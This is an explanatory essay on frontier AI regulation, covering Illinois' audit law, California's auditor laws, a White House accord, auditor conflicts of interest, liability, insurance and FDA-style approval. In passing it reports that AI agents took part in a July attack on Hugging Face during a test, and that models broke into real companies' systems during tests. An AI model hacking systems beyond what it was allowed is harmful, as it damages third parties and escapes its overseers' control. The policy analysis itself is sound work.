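*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must undergo the audits.

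The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may make auditors read these on its premises and restrict their notes. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

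Under the Illinois Act, an auditor mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. California's SB 53 gives nobody the regular job of doing this. The Illinois auditor could also object if the framework left out a required subject, such as the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous abilities, but the Act does not require the auditor to decide whether those thresholds are strict enough.

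California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. It expressly leaves developers free not to hire one, and the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The second, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only auditors on the register may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

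Illinois requires developers to buy audits but does not license the auditors, while California will vet auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Neither state sets the required outcome, which is the government's main task in Clark and Hadfield's scheme. An earlier version of California's SB 813 came closer to doing so. It would have created a commission to write minimum standards based on existing law and advanced safety standards based on emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law asks working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

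### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
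- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training as well as release. This is an advantage over laws whose main duties begin when a company deploys a model, since the July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. But each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will write the standards and best practices themselves at regular meetings.

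According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It could still have indirect legal effects. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might face a legal claim that it had misled the public. California makes a similar allegation against OpenAI over its testing. The accord suggests that lawmakers may eventually want to make the four steps compulsory.

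### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on developers for income has a reason to go easy on them, because a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their best ratings to many risky mortgage investments, and the banks that sold those investments paid for the ratings. Clark and Hadfield discuss this as a warning, along with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAXs in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification on the US government's behalf.

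Europe's private certifiers of medical devices have also failed badly, though Clark and Hadfield drew more hopeful lessons from them. A German certifier approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

Auditors may also depend on a developer for access to its models. METR's investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to an article on the *California is deciding who may verify AI* page of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR still contradicted OpenAI about what the agents were trying to do, but a non-profit that cannot afford this much access needs the developer's goodwill to do the next investigation.

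The new state laws deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result. Under California's AB 1405, auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. They must also list any evidence they could not get, and they may not punish employees who report misconduct. But the final law bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the developer only while the audit is under way. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months afterwards.

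None of these rules stops a developer from choosing a more agreeable auditor next year. To prevent that, the government could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this approach with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

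This is strong evidence for the remedy, but the experiment combined several changes, so it does not show how much each contributed. Repeating measurements would be harder for AI, because two honest testers can get very different scores from the same model. The auditor would have to save its transcripts and a full description of its set-up so that someone else could repeat the test. Illinois could add random assignment without changing what its audits cover, though it might at first struggle to find enough qualified auditors who had not recently worked for one of the developers.

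### Making developers pay for harm

Liability could replace some advance rules. A developer would have to compensate anyone its model hurt, which would encourage it to take precautions without the government telling it how to make the model safe.

Under strict liability, unlike negligence, a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless, only that its activity caused a kind of harm the rule covers. Courts have long applied strict liability to the use of explosives. A demolition company must pay for its neighbours' broken windows even if it took every reasonable precaution, because the company, not the neighbours, chose the dangerous activity and profits from it.

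Under strict liability, a court therefore does not have to decide whether the chance of a model's escape was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, or whether another precaution was worth its cost. The developer makes that comparison itself, and usually knows more than a judge. Under negligence law, a developer that has done everything required pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. Strict liability makes it pay for all of that harm, so it has a reason to go beyond accepted practice by finding a better safeguard or delaying a risky release. However, a developer may withhold a useful model if it has to pay for all the harm but other people get most of the benefit.

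Strict liability does not solve the problem of harm too large for a developer to pay for. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $100 billion. A safeguard that costs $40 million would reduce the chance to 1 in 5,000. If p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss and A is the most that the developer can pay, its expected payout is

p × (the smaller of L and A)

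The safeguard reduces the expected harm from $100 million to $20 million, so it is well worth $40 million to society. Whether it is worth that much to the developer depends on A.

| Most the developer can pay | Expected payout without the safeguard | Expected payout with it | Does the developer gain by spending $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $4 million | No, it saves only $16 million |
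| $50 billion | $50 million | $10 million | It breaks even |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million | Yes, it saves $80 million |

A company worth $20 billion would lose everything in a $20 billion disaster and could lose no more in a $100 billion one. Its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Negligence law has the same weakness. The largest AI companies could pay for much bigger disasters than smaller companies could, but no company could pay for a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars.

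### Insurance

Lawmakers could require each developer to carry enough insurance to cover the loss. If a developer in the example had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million without the safeguard and $20 million with it, before the insurer's costs and profit. Even the company worth $20 billion would then buy the safeguard. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company and demand other precautions, acting as a kind of private regulator.

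This requires the insurer to know the probability of an accident, but nobody has accident records for AI like those car insurers use. Without them, an insurer might charge every developer the same high premium, which would give none of them a reason to be more careful, or refuse to sell the cover. A fault in one widely used model could also harm thousands of customers at once, which would be much harder for an insurer to survive than the same number of unrelated accidents.

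In the United States, nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and federal law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. The arrangement pays for a serious accident, but it gives operators no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests another way to make developers liable for the largest harms. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have become an uninsurable disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. The developer would then pay for some of its worst risks while it still had money. But the court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, so this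 approach also depends on an unknown probability.

Liability can also be combined with audits, as early drafts of SB 813 tried to do. At first, the bill would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later draft would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Either version would have made a lenient certifier valuable to developers. The law as passed makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so developers still have a reason to be careful, but they have less reason to volunteer for an audit that the law does not require.

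### Approval before release

Medicines regulators can stop a product before it hurts anyone. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could do the same for frontier models. Under approval regulation, as they define it, the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed.

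A company with a new drug tests it on animals, then on healthy people to check for toxicity, and then on patients to see whether it is safe and works. The regulator follows these trials and reviews extensive results before deciding whether to approve the drug. After approval, it can demand more trials or withdraw the drug. Because the regulator is likely to be harder to satisfy than the company's own managers, the company tests more than it otherwise would. The company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since much of its future profit depends on drugs that still need approval. That incentive could be strong in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

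Current American policy is much weaker. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order gives officials time to prepare for a new model but no power to block its release. The framework for these reviews was still not public in September, when a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release it.

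Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying the FDA would work, partly because an AI product is harder to define than a drug. A drug is a particular molecule, but developers constantly adjust their models, and connecting a model to new tools can greatly change its abilities. An agency would receive too many applications if it required a new one after every change, but otherwise it would soon be responsible for models it had never seen.

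They also point to deep uncertainty, in which nobody can list the possible harms or assign probabilities to them. Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have well-tested ways to measure them. Drug trials usually include enough patients to reveal the main side effects. With AI models, people disagree about which harms to look for, and no trial of reasonable size will reveal a disaster that has never happened.

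Frontier AI also involves many organisations. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, so approval of the first company's model would provide little assurance about the third company's product. Harm may also spread to people who never chose to use the model. Some medicines can also harm people who don't take them, but specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs.

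Other conditions for approval are easier to meet. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, and only a few companies train frontier models. They also note that a regulator can veto research as well as sales. In the United States, a drug must have an approved status before anyone studies it in people. An AI agency could require permission before a company tested a model's hacking skills without safeguards. This requirement would have covered OpenAI's test in July, whereas approval only before release would have come too late. The decision would also be simpler, because an inspector can check containment directly.

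Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval in the future. They expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to solve some of these problems, and they note that in many industries approval exists alongside liability and other forms of regulation.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure and auditing with registration, which makes companies tell the government which models they have, and licensing, which makes them get permission to operate. It considers whether each tool is technically possible and whether an agency could run it. It warns that a rule can be badly matched to the harm it is meant to reduce, and that the rule's goals can conflict, as when better privacy protection makes a model less accurate.

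| Tool | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Position in the US in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The rule may demand information that nobody can collect | Officials need the expertise to choose and verify the information | In force in California, and due to begin in New York in January 2027 |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Too many models, evasion, and poor coordination between agencies | Due to begin in Illinois in January 2027 |
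| Licensing | It is hard to set standards without knowing how people will use the model | Supervision and enforcement | No frontier AI law requires it; proposals in Congress would let the government block some models |
| Auditing | It is hard to find uniform criteria that auditors can apply | Keeping auditors independent | Required in Illinois from 2028; California's register is due by 2029 |

Lawmakers have made disclosure practical by asking for documents that developers can produce, such as safety frameworks and incident reports. Connecticut has taken a narrower approach, with rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. State officials still need the expertise to check what they receive.

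Illinois' registration system avoids the problem of volume by covering very few companies. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. However, the system uses revenue and computing power to decide who must register, which creates the mismatch with risk that Guha and colleagues warned about.

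Licensing has made the least progress, and Guha and colleagues' other concern about it, that it may protect established companies from new competitors, is still as hard to dismiss. Auditing has advanced further in law. Audits lack common criteria, and the state laws partly avoid this problem by having auditors examine companies' compliance and internal controls. Guha and colleagues describe audits as effective but expensive, though the expense should matter less for companies with revenue above $500 million than for the AI industry as a whole. Congress may extend the use of audits. Lau and colleagues report that a November draft of the FRONTIER Act would add them for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

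In 2024 Guha and colleagues also questioned whether rules on language models would do much to prevent biological weapons. They showed that Wikipedia gave pointers similar to those chatbots had given in a widely reported experiment, and suggested that controlling laboratories and raw materials might be more effective. Their concern is reasonable because the evidence on biology is still thin. Their argument is much less convincing for hacking, now that AI models have broken into real companies' systems during tests.

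### Where foreseeability and thresholds return

A regulatory market cannot work until the government sets an outcome as a performance threshold for the private regulators. In the drone example, the government can count crashes. For biological weapons, a private regulator whose clients had never contributed to an attack may just have been lucky, so the government would have to judge it by tests of its clients' models and safeguards. If a state sets no outcome, as in Illinois, auditors have to work with the developer's own thresholds. Because the Illinois Act, like SB 53, covers only foreseeable risks, an auditor who notices that a framework omits some danger also has to decide whether the developer should have foreseen it.

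Strict liability applies whether or not the developer was careful, but judges may still limit it to foreseeable harm. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from an English tannery seeped underground and contaminated a water company's well more than a mile away. The company relied on a rule that imposes strict liability when dangerous substances escape from someone's land. The House of Lords rejected the claim because nobody at the tannery could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm when the spills happened. By the same reasoning, a developer could escape strict liability for an unprecedented kind of accident that it could not reasonably have foreseen.

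The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, has a similar limit. A victim does not need to prove negligence, but a manufacturer can generally avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Lawmakers could remove such defences for frontier AI, but they would still need a threshold to decide which models or companies the stricter rule covered. A compulsory insurance scheme would also need a minimum amount of cover.

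An approval agency needs both standards before it can decide any case, because it has to choose which dangers the developer must test for and then how much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits. This moves much of the work of foreseeing risks from the developer to the agency. If an approved model later caused a disaster of a kind the agency's experts had not thought to test for, the developer could argue in court that no careful company would have foreseen it either.
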